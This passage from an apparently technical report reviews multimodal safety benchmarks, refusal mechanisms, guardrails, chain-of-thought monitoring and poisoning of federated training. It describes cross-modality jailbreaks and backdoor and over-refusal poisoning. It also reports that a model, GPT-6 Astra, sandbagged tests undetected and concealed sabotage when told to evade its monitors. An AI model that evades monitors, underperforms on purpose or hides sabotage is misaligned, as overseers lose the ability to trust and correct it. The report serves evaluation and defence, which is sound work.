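and calculate consistency as e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of S across the 24 versions. A perfectly consistent model scores 1, and a σ of 0.1 gives 0.61. They tested eleven models. The table shows harmful-answer rates for seven of them.

| Model | One modality | Text and one other | Text, speech and image or video | Consistency |
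|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.83 |

VITA-1.5 gave the fewest harmful answers of these models when requests used one modality, but it gave harmful answers to more than a third of requests that combined modalities. Testing each modality separately would have missed this. Unified-IO 2 had the highest consistency score of all eleven models because it was unsafe nearly everywhere, so a consistency score means little without the average level of safety. The averages also hide weak spots, such as the test version where Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, which paired text with speech. There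 it gave harmful answers to 50.8% of the requests it understood.

Some of the published safety scores can't be right. With three modalities, Gemini 3 Pro's published score is 0.75, but its harmful-answer rate of 27.5% and refusal rate of 63.5% mean that its average score can be at most about 0.69. Gemini 3 Flash has a similar discrepancy. The consistency scores depend on these safety scores, so they may also be wrong for both models.

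Small differences in the rates are also weak evidence. Language models voted on whether answers were harmful, and when three people checked 500 answers, their majority verdict matched the models' vote in 89.6% of cases. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models tested.

Pan and colleagues made some of their pictures with an image generator, and a generated picture may not mean quite the same as the original request. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, instead displayed the words of a request as an image or video, or converted them to speech. Their benchmark has 520 harmful and 500 harmless requests, each in 11 versions.

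Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of the harmful requests given entirely in one modality. When requests were split between two modalities, it refused 78.9% with text and an image, 83.7% with text and speech, and 74.2% with text and video. MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused only about half of the split requests.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline entirely to the interaction between modalities. But only the combined versions divide the request into parts. Their comparison doesn't include a divided request in text alone, so dividing the request may cause some of the decline.

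Both benchmarks use deliberately harmful requests. *MCBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process vision, audio and speech together, treats such requests as a separate problem from the one it studies, safety across several contexts. A good result on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

### What happens to the refusal inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the missed refusals in the activations of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For each modality or combination m, they calculated a refusal vector,

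v_m = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests),

and compared its length and direction with those of the refusal vector for text. If ρ is the ratio of the two lengths and θ is the angle between them, then ρ cos θ measures how strongly the new vector points in the text direction.

For speech alone, the product ρ cos θ was about 0.98, so speech produced almost the same refusal signal as text. For combinations, ρ was between 0.45 and 0.72, and cos θ was between 0.73 and 0.86. With ρ = 0.6 and cos θ = 0.8, for example, the signal is 0.48 times as strong as for text. The researchers attribute 88.3% of the variation in the signal to length (ρ) and 9.8% to direction (cos θ).

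They conclude that the refusal signal shrinks when modalities are combined. However, the vector would also be shorter if the model recognised harm in fewer requests. If it processed half of the harmful requests exactly like harmless ones, the difference between the averages would be half as large, even with a full-strength signal for the other half. The shorter vector may therefore reflect the missed refusals without showing what caused them.

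Li, Zhang and colleagues searched for individual neurons that cause refusal. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests and measured whether the model became less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. Other neurons can take over when one is disabled, so the researchers disabled the neurons they had found and searched again, for three rounds in total.

A search using text requests found an average of 88 neurons per model that respond to harmful text, less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them reduced refusals of harmful text by an average of 43 percentage points. It also reduced refusals by 20 points when only the picture was harmful, so refusing a harmful picture depends partly on the same neurons. The same search with images found between zero and nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect on new images.

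The researchers also conclude that text refusal occupies about five directions in activation space, while visual refusal needs at least 50. The evidence for this is weaker, because removing the five text directions from Qwen2.5-VL lowered refusals by only 5 percentage points. Most of the model's text refusals must therefore depend on something else.

Studies also disagree about which way images shift a model's activations. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) found that adding an image moves them towards the "safe" side, which would explain missed refusals. D'Incà and colleagues found that in Gemma 3, the activations for both harmful and harmless pictures lay far towards refusal. Inspectors therefore have to measure the shift in each new model before correcting for it.

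### Repairs

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes an early attempt at such a correction, which changed the activations for inputs with images while the model was running. LLaVA-7B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 61.53% to as low as 3.15%.

D'Incà and colleagues estimated the shift with plain, randomly coloured images, which contain nothing harmful or meaningful. They averaged the activations for these images and subtracted this average, μ, from the activation h of a new input. They then measured

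score = (h − μ) · d,

where d is the refusal direction they had found using only text. If the score is positive, the method pushes the activation further towards refusal. If it isn't, the method leaves the activation alone.

Suppose that, without the correction, a harmful picture scores 0.9, a harmless one 0.5 and the plain images 0.7 on average. All the scores are positive, so the method would push the model towards refusal for every picture. The correction subtracts the 0.7 average. The harmful picture then scores 0.2 and the harmless one −0.2, so the method pushes towards refusal only for the harmful picture.

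The researchers asked five models to caption harmful and harmless pictures. Qwen3-VL's refusals rose from 14.2% to 78.5% for harmful pictures and from 0.1% to 2.2% for harmless ones. InternVL 3.5's rose from 11.2% to 70.4% for harmful pictures, but it also refused 10.3% of the harmless ones. The subtraction was essential for Molmo2, which refused 99.2% of harmless pictures without it.

The text-trained probes that failed on images in the study by Li, Geng and colleagues may therefore be partly fixable, because part of a text-trained direction's failure can come from a shift that researchers can correct without collecting any harmful images. The repair also worked on video in some models. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for harmful videos paired with harmless text rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, while InternVL 3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. However, the repair reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a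 test of questions about images, from 50.8% to 38.2%.

Wang and colleagues trained small networks that set how strongly to push an activation towards refusal at each layer. Across three models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 69.9% to 91.2%. However, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's acceptance rate for harmless spoken requests in one dataset fell from 86.0% to 76.0%.

The training examples covered text, speech, text with images and text with video, but no combination of three modalities. On text, speech and video together, MiniCPM-o 2.6's refusal rate fell slightly, from 58.4% to 54.9%, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's rose from 53.7% to nearly 100%. The published comparison includes no harmless requests in this combination, so the repaired Qwen model may be refusing almost everything presented in it.

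Pan and colleagues used MiniCPM-o 2.6 to compare changing a model's activations with fine-tuning it. The activation change from *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* reduced harmful answers from 62.3% to 39.5% for text with an image, and from 61.3% to 53.3% for text, speech and an image. Fine-tuning on VLGuard, a dataset of images and text, reduced them to 13.6% and 25.2%, respectively.

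Fine-tuning on VLGuard also reduced the rate of harmful answers to text with speech from 49.8% to 16.9%, although the dataset contains no sound. Safety training can therefore carry over to a modality it doesn't include. It carried over least well to requests that combined text, speech and an image, where the model still gave a harmful answer to a quarter of the requests it understood.

### Safety classifiers for images and sound

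Operators can also add a separate classifier, often called a guardrail, that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that accepts any combination of text, images, video and sound, and outputs a safe or unsafe label, the kind of violation and an explanation. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) trains a similar classifier on reasoning generated by larger models, with one teacher model for sound and others for the remaining modalities. The classifier may copy its teachers' mistakes, which could differ between sound and images.

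PerceptGuard, a classifier from *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), processes the whole input at once, so it can detect harm that arises only when parts of the input are combined. The paper reports that PerceptGuard had the highest average F1 of the models tested on all 32 tasks. That average gives more weight to tasks with more examples, so a classifier could do poorly on a small set of recordings and still rank first.

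Classifiers that read a model's activations can perform very differently across models. Wang and colleagues tested one called OmniGuard, which is separate from the other system of that name. On text, speech and images together, it raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's refusal rate from 52.5% to 75.3% but left MiniCPM-o 2.6's at about 25%. With Baichuan-Omni-1.5, it raised refusals of harmful speech in one dataset from 94.7% to 99.0%, but the share of harmless speech the model accepted fell from 78.8% to 35.0%.

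D'Incà and colleagues tested SASA, whose training data includes images. With Gemma 3, it refused 90.0% of harmful images but also 71.1% of harmless ones. With Qwen3-VL, it refused 20.1% of harmful images and 2.5% of harmless ones. An operator who switches models therefore can't assume that the classifier results from the old model still apply.

False alarms matter more in a real service than in most benchmarks because few requests are harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful pictures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its F1 is 92%. In a service where one picture in 1,000 is harmful, every 100,000 pictures will include 100 harmful ones. The classifier will flag 90 of those and 4,995 harmless pictures, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

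*Omni-UBench* (2026) reports the false alarm rate on harmless inputs separately. It also includes three classifiers trained on text, images and sound but not video, to test whether they can recognise harm in a modality they weren't trained on.

### What developers report for each modality

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the results of their own safety tests in system cards or model cards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the model takes in text and images and produces only text, so there are no sound or video inputs to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers several kinds of text test, including difficult conversations, safety for users under 18, and attempts to get around refusals.

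The card tests images with forbidden requests that combine text with a picture. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra generally gave safe responses more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Since every request includes text, Li, Zhang and colleagues' neutral instruction would be a useful addition, as it leaves the picture as the only source of harm.

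Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes the model's safety as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. It reports that the model responds harmlessly to single harmful requests at a high rate and rarely refuses harmless ones. An overall result like this can't show whether the model handles images less safely than text.

Pan and colleagues independently tested Google's models across modalities. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers at almost the same rate when requests used a single modality, but Gemini 3 Pro did so about twice as often when requests combined text with one other modality. The researchers used Google's online service, so any filters Google applies there could also have affected the results.

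These results don't support a ranking of the three companies, because each set of tests uses different requests and different rules for what counts as safe.

### How many tests each combination needs

A model that accepts text, images, sound and video can receive 2⁴ − 1 = 15 different combinations of them. Suppose an inspector runs n tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

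p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 tests, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.99%. If the 300 tests consist of 20 for each combination, the bound for any one combination is 13.9%.

The overall bound can therefore be correct even when the model has a serious weakness in one combination. Suppose the model fails 10% of the time on speech with video and never fails on anything else. If every combination is equally common, the overall failure rate is only 0.67%. The chance that the model passes all 20 tests of speech with video is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

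Showing with 95% confidence that one combination fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 tests without a failure, or 4,485 tests for all 15 combinations. Each bound has its own 5% risk of error, so an inspector who wants 95% confidence that all 15 hold at once can divide that 5% by 15, which raises the number to 568 tests per combination and 8,520 in total. In Omni-SafetyBench, 972 tests of a single version without a failure would give an upper bound of about 0.3%, but every model tested failed far too often for this to apply.

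All these bounds assume that the inspector draws the tests independently and at random from the requests the bound is meant to cover. Benchmarks rarely meet this condition. Pan and colleagues took their requests from five existing datasets, and 439 of the 972 came from one of them. A reworded request also adds less information than a new one. If 300 tests consist of 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the inspector has effectively run 30 tests and the bound is 9.5%.

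The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every failure and that the model doesn't change. Attackers look for requests that make the model fail and then repeat them, so a failure rate below 1% on ordinary requests doesn't limit how often an attacker can succeed.

Even the 15 combinations are a simplification. Photographs and pictures of written words both count as images, but the models Li, Zhang and colleagues tested refused them at different rates. Testing these separately, along with different languages, recording qualities and video lengths, would quickly raise the number of tests to tens of thousands.

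### Why a failed test doesn't identify the component

OpenAI describes several layers of protection around its image generator GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, which check the text request, any pictures the user supplies, the text and pictures together, and finally the generated image. OpenAI also tests the whole system with requests designed to produce forbidden images. If such an image reaches the user, the test shows that the system failed, but not whether one check made a mistake, never ran or received the wrong input.

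Successful tests can be just as hard to interpret. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates requests the system blocks from those the model itself declines in words. It also counts how often the output is harmless without any refusal. GPT-5 had a higher overall rate of harmless outcomes than Gemini 2.5, but most of GPT-5's harmless outcomes came from refusals. Removing the blocking layer could change its result a great deal.

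*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many of the refusals credited to a guardrail are due to the guardrail rather than the model. Suppose a service stops 95 of 100 harmful requests, and the model would have refused 90 of them on its own. The guardrail then adds only five. If the operator switches to a model that refuses 40, they can't predict from the earlier test how many requests the service will stop. They would have to test the model and the guardrail separately as well as together.

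The paper also stresses that a guardrail can judge only the inputs it receives. A guardrail that reads only text can't react to a harmful picture, even if the model behind it can interpret the picture correctly. Adding a visual safety signal to the image wouldn't help either.

When different companies run the encoder and the language model, an unsafe answer has more possible causes. The service might have cropped the picture, the encoder might have missed the dangerous object, or the language model might have recognised it and answered anyway. Asking the model to describe the picture, as Pan and colleagues did, helps narrow down the cause. If the model describes the object correctly, the information reached the language model and the failure came later. If it doesn't, the cause is still uncertain, because models often have visual evidence they don't use, as Veikherman and colleagues found.

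An inspector can repeat a failed request with the guardrail switched off, or replace its picture with an accurate written description. If the model refuses the description but not the picture, the problem is in how it processes or uses the image. The inspector needs the operator's help to switch off the guardrail, and both comparisons are valid only if the service runs the same model each time.

Finding the faulty component doesn't guarantee that anyone can repair it without side effects. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether researchers can find a model's internal safety signal and change it selectively. Such tests matter because, in D'Incà and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5, the repair that made the model refuse more harmful pictures also cut its accuracy on MMMU by a quarter.

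## Monitoring written reasoning about non-text input

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, which can be a person or a second model, reads this text and can learn things that the answer alone doesn't show, such as whether a model refused to open a file because it judged the file dangerous or because it misread the filename. Like behavioural testing, this monitoring requires no access to activations. The studies in this section all used whole models, so they provide evidence about multimodality but not about distribution.

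A chain of thought is faithful if it agrees with what determined the answer. The explanation "I chose B because a note on the picture recommends B" may be faithful even if B is wrong, while an explanation that gives only sound reasons for B is unfaithful if the model would have chosen C without the note. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) explains that the internal process is hard to interpret directly, so researchers look for behaviour that contradicts the text. For example, a hint may change the answer although the model never mentions it. Passing such a test is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it.

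What a monitor can read depends on the form the reasoning takes.

| Form of the reasoning | What a monitor receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An image goes in and the model reasons in text | The text, and the image if the operator passes it on | Anything the model took from the image but didn't write down |
| The model crops, draws or generates images while reasoning | The text and the intermediate images | Evidence that the model used those images |
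| The intermediate steps are vectors | The input and the answer | A readable account of what happened in between |

Operators can also withhold readable reasoning. According to OpenAI, the outside evaluator Apollo Research could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for two days but had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. In tests of text-only models with misleading hints, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that a monitor reading only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases where the model acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning.

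### Misleading cues in pictures and in words

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) compared cues in text with similar cues in images. They asked twelve models 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the photograph, a thicker box, and the objects' left-right position.

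Each question had one version where the cue favoured the right answer and one where it favoured the wrong one. The researchers examined a model's reasoning when it got the first version right and the second wrong. GPT-4.1 judged whether the model relied on the cue, mentioned it but discarded it, or never mentioned it.

Written reasoning mentioned reliance on cues much more often in models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, than in the other models, where the rate was close to zero. Even in the models trained with reinforcement learning, it mentioned reliance on image cues less often than on text cues, and it almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or an object's position.

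The kind of cue also matters, not just whether it is in the image. When classifying birds as water or land birds, all the models acknowledged using the background at significant rates. None acknowledged using a person's gender to predict their hair colour, though many mentioned gender. A monitor that only searches the text for a cue would therefore mistake some mentions for acknowledgements. The researchers suggest that models mention cues that seem reasonable to use.

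In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on pictures with added marks that suggested a wrong answer. They used only pictures for which the model had answered correctly without the marks. The table gives exact counts of how many answers that agreed with the marks came with reasoning that mentioned them.

| Model | Coloured shapes | Photographs with recoloured objects |
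|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 of 44 | 0 of 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 of 8 | No answers followed the marks |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27 of 31 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model's openness about cues in simple drawings says little about its openness with photographs.

The researchers then added a text hint that endorsed the same wrong answer. On 50 scenes with coloured shapes, Qwen2.5-VL's errors rose from 44 to 49, while errors where it mentioned neither cue fell from 40 to 6. Someone counting only these unacknowledged errors would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was misled slightly more often. The model mentioned the text hint in 40 of the 49 errors and the marks in only eight. These counts can't show whether it failed to detect the marks or detected them without reporting them. Reading its activations could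 help distinguish the two.

Asking the models to give visual evidence and mention any cue didn't reliably make them harder to mislead. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-VL's unacknowledged errors on 40 scenes with shapes fell from six to zero, but its total errors stayed at 39. On 65 photographs, the share of answers that followed the cues rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

Small tests of commercial models with cues in both text and images also gave mixed results. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 questions about shapes and mentioned at least one cue every time. The results can't be used to rank the models because the tasks differ.

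### Removing an object from the picture

Planted hints are unusual, and a monitor also needs to know whether models report the ordinary contents of a picture that affect their answers. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, used image-editing software to remove one object from the picture in each of about 5,300 test questions, many of which shared a picture with others. They asked eight open models the same question about both versions and measured the change in the answer probabilities:

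shift = ½ Σ |p_k − p′_k|.

Here p_k and p′_k are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. If the probabilities of three answers change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this shift and whether the model mentions the object. It is 0 if mentions are unrelated to the object's effect and 1 if they match it perfectly.

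Chains of thought scored an average of 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other. Explanations that the models wrote after answering scored higher, at 0.303 and 0.264, which is surprising because these explanations can't have influenced the answers.

Part of the gap may come from noise. The researchers also ran 500 pictures through the software without removing anything, and tested Qwen3.5-9B on the results. With a chain of thought, the average shift was 0.079, compared with 0.138 when an object was removed. With explanations written afterwards, it was 0.035 without removal and 0.096 with it. More than half of the shift with a chain of thought appeared even when the object was still there. Such noise would weaken the correlation, and it seems to affect chains of thought more.

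A simpler score in the same study counts a failure only if the model's top answer changes and the model doesn't mention the object. Chains of thought scored 86% to 94%. But the top answer changed for only 13.8% of the 500 pictures, so a model that never mentioned the object would still have scored 86.2% on that set.

### Whether a monitor needs the picture

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning what influenced an answer. They displayed entire maths problems as images and added a misleading hint as text, such as a professor's supposed answer. The text contained nothing else of use, so a model that relied on text was relying on the hint. Their measure is roughly

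score = (share of influenced answers caught) × (share of other answers cleared).

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while guessing scores 0.25.

Some monitors were told that there might be a hint. Others were not, and had to decide whether the model had relied mainly on the text or the image. The informed monitors did better on two Qwen3-VL models trained to reason at length, which mentioned hints more often. The uninformed monitors did better on two older models without this training, whose short reasoning often contradicted the image. The longer reasoning could present an answer taken from the hint as if it came from the image. This is worrying because operators mostly monitor models trained to reason at length, and usually don't know in advance what a misleading cue will look like.

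For most types of hint, moving the hint into the image barely changed its influence or the monitor's score. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Balasubramanian and colleagues' finding that written reasoning states the influence of image cues less often, since a monitor can sometimes infer an influence that the reasoning doesn't state. A written hint is also easier to describe than a visual cue such as a slightly thicker box.

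We know of no published test that gives the same monitor the same reasoning with and without the picture. The picture should help in some cases. In one of Rahimiakbar and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL wrote that a purple shape was red, and a monitor without the picture would have no basis for flagging the error. But the picture also contains the marks that misled the model, and they may mislead the monitor too.

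If a model is split between parties, the monitor may not have access to the non-text input. SAGE, the smart-glasses system described earlier, keeps raw images on the glasses, so a monitor on the device that runs the language model would have to judge the reasoning without them.

### Speech and other sound

Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, ran a related experiment on Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. They had a synthetic voice repeat a wrong answer over the recordings, at most about as loud as the original sound. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy at recognising animals fell from about 75% to about 25%.

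Another language model rated, from 1 to 5, how closely the reasoning matched the reasoning for the original recording. The average for this test was 3.04, which shows that the reasoning changed, but the rating did not measure whether the reasoning mentioned the voice. We know of no experiment that counts how often reasoning mentions such cues in speech or video.

The researchers also replaced recordings with silence. On one dataset, Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning still scored 3.65 for similarity, and they conclude that the model often described sounds that weren't there. Qwen2.5-Omni more often reported that it couldn't hear anything. A monitor with only the text could easily accept an invented description that checking the recording would immediately expose.

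Mousavi and colleagues then shortened the reasoning, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler text. The answers changed more as the damage increased, and they conclude that the reasoning is generally faithful to the answer. An experiment by Rahimiakbar and colleagues suggests another explanation, that reasoning text can change an answer simply because it contains one. Given 50 photographs with misleading cues and the reasoning it had written under those cues, Qwen2.5-VL answered three correctly. It answered 30 correctly when that text was replaced with its reasoning for the unmarked photographs, and 38 when it was given only its earlier answer. When the answer was edited out of the reasoning, it answered one correctly.

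### Images inside the reasoning

Some models crop or draw on an image while they reason. If a model is reading a road sign, for example, a monitor can check whether the crop contains the sign. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, propose checking whether the visual material is relevant to the question and whether it is sufficient to answer it.

Liu and colleagues found that the visual steps in the models' reasoning were often wrong even when the answer was right. Corrupting these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, so the models seem to have made little use of them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewarded models for including visual steps whether or not they were correct. They report that a different training method makes the steps considerably more faithful.

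A correct crop is therefore weak evidence about how the model reached its answer. An inspector who can rerun the model could replace the crop with an irrelevant one and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably came from the original picture or a guess.

### Steps that nobody can read

Even a model that writes out its reasoning computes vectors before producing each token, and a monitor that reads only the text cannot see them. Monitoring becomes harder when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing anything. In a looped Transformer, for example, activations pass through the same layers several times before the model produces the next token.

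Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in GPT-6 Astra had alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they didn't necessarily think it made Astra itself harder to monitor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's increased control over its written reasoning.

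Visual processing may also affect reasoning that appears purely verbal. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) concludes from changes to internal activations that multimodal training alters how the language model itself reasons about text-only problems. The experiments suggest that a chain of thought can omit visual or spatial representations even when the user hasn't supplied an image, though they don't show whether the model constructs anything like a mental picture.

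### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. When told to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes concealed sabotage.

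The overview stresses that these findings come largely from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The system card also reports a decline on ordinary tests, mostly because Astra writes shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. But Astra can now do many more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only Astra's actions to check.

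Astra accepts images, but OpenAI doesn't describe any of its monitorability tests as using them. The tests cover areas such as coding, health questions and science problems. The reported decline in monitorability therefore can't show whether Astra's reasoning about images has also become less monitorable. The separate image tests measure only whether its responses are safe.

### Written reasoning as one layer among several

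Given these results, a chain of thought that mentions no problem is only weak evidence that there is none. A chain of thought that does reveal a problem is still useful, because a monitor may learn of a plan before the model acts on it. It can also help distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance, which may look the same in the model's behavior.

Combining monitors helps most when they miss different cases. Suppose a reasoning monitor catches 60% of sabotage attempts and an action monitor catches 50%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 80%. If the action monitor catches only attempts that the reasoning monitor also catches, the total stays at 60%.

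OpenAI's sabotage tests support monitoring a model's actions along with its written reasoning. Astra often evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, but almost never evaded a sensitive monitor, built for the test, that also covered its actions. OpenAI's production system, which has to limit false alarms, did less well at raising the most urgent alerts. For multimodal models, an operator could also rerun important requests with the picture altered and monitor the model's activations.

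*Why Models Know But Don't Say* similarly recommends monitoring answers, reasoning and activations, because in 11.8% of cases the models didn't acknowledge the hint in either their reasoning or their answers. OpenAI is also investigating activation monitoring. It says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well outside training, but it hasn't specified the limit.

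## Experiments on training shared between several parties

When several parties train a model together, an inspector has to find out both what the finished model does and what each party contributed. Most experiments in this section simulate this kind of training with text models, so they provide evidence about distributed training but not about multimodal models. The few that involve images are identified.

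### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging is the standard form of the federated learning described earlier. In each round, the coordinator sends out the current weights W, and each party taking part trains the model on its own n_i examples and returns only the change in the weights, ΔW_i. The coordinator then adds the weighted average of these changes to the old weights:

W_new = W + Σ (n_i / n) ΔW_i,

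where n is the total number of examples held by the parties in that round.

Parties training a large language model together often keep its original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to those weights. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used adapters with 3.41 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.04% of the model's size. A coordinator can easily store and compare updates this small, but their effect on the model's behaviour is still unknown.

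### How secure aggregation hides a harmful update

An update can reveal something about the data used to compute it, so some systems hide the individual updates from the coordinator. Suppose one party's update is 5 and another's is 7. The two parties agree on a secret random number, say 100. The first adds it and sends 105, while the second subtracts it and sends −93. The coordinator can add these to get the correct total, 12, but can't work out either original number.

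With only two parties, each could work out the other's number by subtracting its own from the total, so real systems need more than two. For a weighted average, each party multiplies its update by its number of examples before hiding the result.

If the first party contributes 50 instead of 5, the coordinator receives 150 and −93, which add up to 57. This total may look suspicious, but the masking that protects private data also prevents the coordinator from identifying which party is responsible. If the harmful update is of normal size, even the total looks normal.

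The coordinator could compare the totals from different groups of parties, but this can reveal the individual contributions that the masking was supposed to hide. If it knows the total for A, B and C and the total for A and B, it can subtract to find C's contribution. Cryptographic proofs can limit the size of a hidden update, but a small update can still be harmful. An inspector can always test the combined model, but may be unable to trace the cause if it is unsafe.

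### Harmful contributions to language models

Tao and colleagues measured how much damage harmful parties can do when the coordinator simply averages the updates. They simulated ten parties with 500 examples each and trained for 100 rounds, with three randomly chosen parties in each round. They then sent the model harmful requests and counted the safe answers twice, once with a pattern-matching check and once with a language model as judge. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with one pair of honest and harmful datasets. Usefulness is scored out of 10 on ordinary requests.

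| Harmful parties | Safe by pattern matching | Safe according to the judge | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 90.8% | 75.8% | 2.72 |
| 2 of 10 | 60.8% | 20.8% | 3.18 |
| 3 of 10 | 51.7% | 14.8% | 3.18 |
| 4 of 10 | 43.3% | 7.3% | 3.28 |
| 5 of 10 | 45.8% | 7.7% | 3.34 |

Two harmful parties were enough to cause most of the drop in safety. The usefulness score rose slightly, so a coordinator who checked only ordinary performance would have had no reason to worry. With another honest dataset, usefulness fell slightly, from 4.17 to between 3.78 and 4.01, while the share of answers the judge considered safe fell from 53.9% to between 5.0% and 10.6%.

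Harmful parties can also make a model refuse too much. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows that they can make the shared model refuse requests about a topic of their choice. A safety test that only counts refusals would miss this problem or even score it as an improvement. The paper also reports that helpfulness and safety both tended to fall when 20% of the parties were harmful.

*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from federated training of models that match pictures with text. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, had a success rate above 90%. These models don't generate text, and the parties share a few learned input vectors instead of the model's weights. Every party has both pictures and text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when parties have different modalities.

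### How well defences work

Many older defences compare the updates with one another and remove or weaken those that look unusual. Tao and colleagues tested seven of them on Llama-3.1-8B with three harmful parties out of ten. Across four pairs of datasets, the judge rated at most 21% of the answers safe with any of these defences. Without a defence the figure was 6% to 15%, and without harmful parties it was 53% to 76%.

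The test was difficult for these defences because only three parties took part in each round. With three harmful parties among ten, the chance that at least two of the three chosen are harmful is 22/120, or about 18%. In those rounds, a filter based on the majority will accept the harmful updates. *FedGraph* (2026) gives another reason why such filters fail. Honest parties have different data, so their updates are spread out, while harmful parties share a goal, so their updates tend to lie close together. A filter that treats closeness as a sign of honesty can therefore favour the harmful updates.

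Tao and colleagues' own defence is a linear classifier that works much like a probe but reads changes in weights instead of activations. They train it beforehand on labelled examples of honest and harmful updates. During training, it gives each party a trust factor s_i between 0 and 1, and the party's share of the average becomes

n_i s_i / Σ n_j s_j.

If three parties have equally many examples and trust factors of 1, 1 and 0.1, the distrusted party's share falls from 33% to about 5%. If the average trust factor in a round is below 0.2, the coordinator skips the round.

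With three harmful parties, the best version of this defence brought the share of answers judged safe to between 51% and 79%, about the same as without harmful parties. For the pair of datasets in the table above, the share still reached 75% when half of the parties were harmful. Training took about 3% longer.

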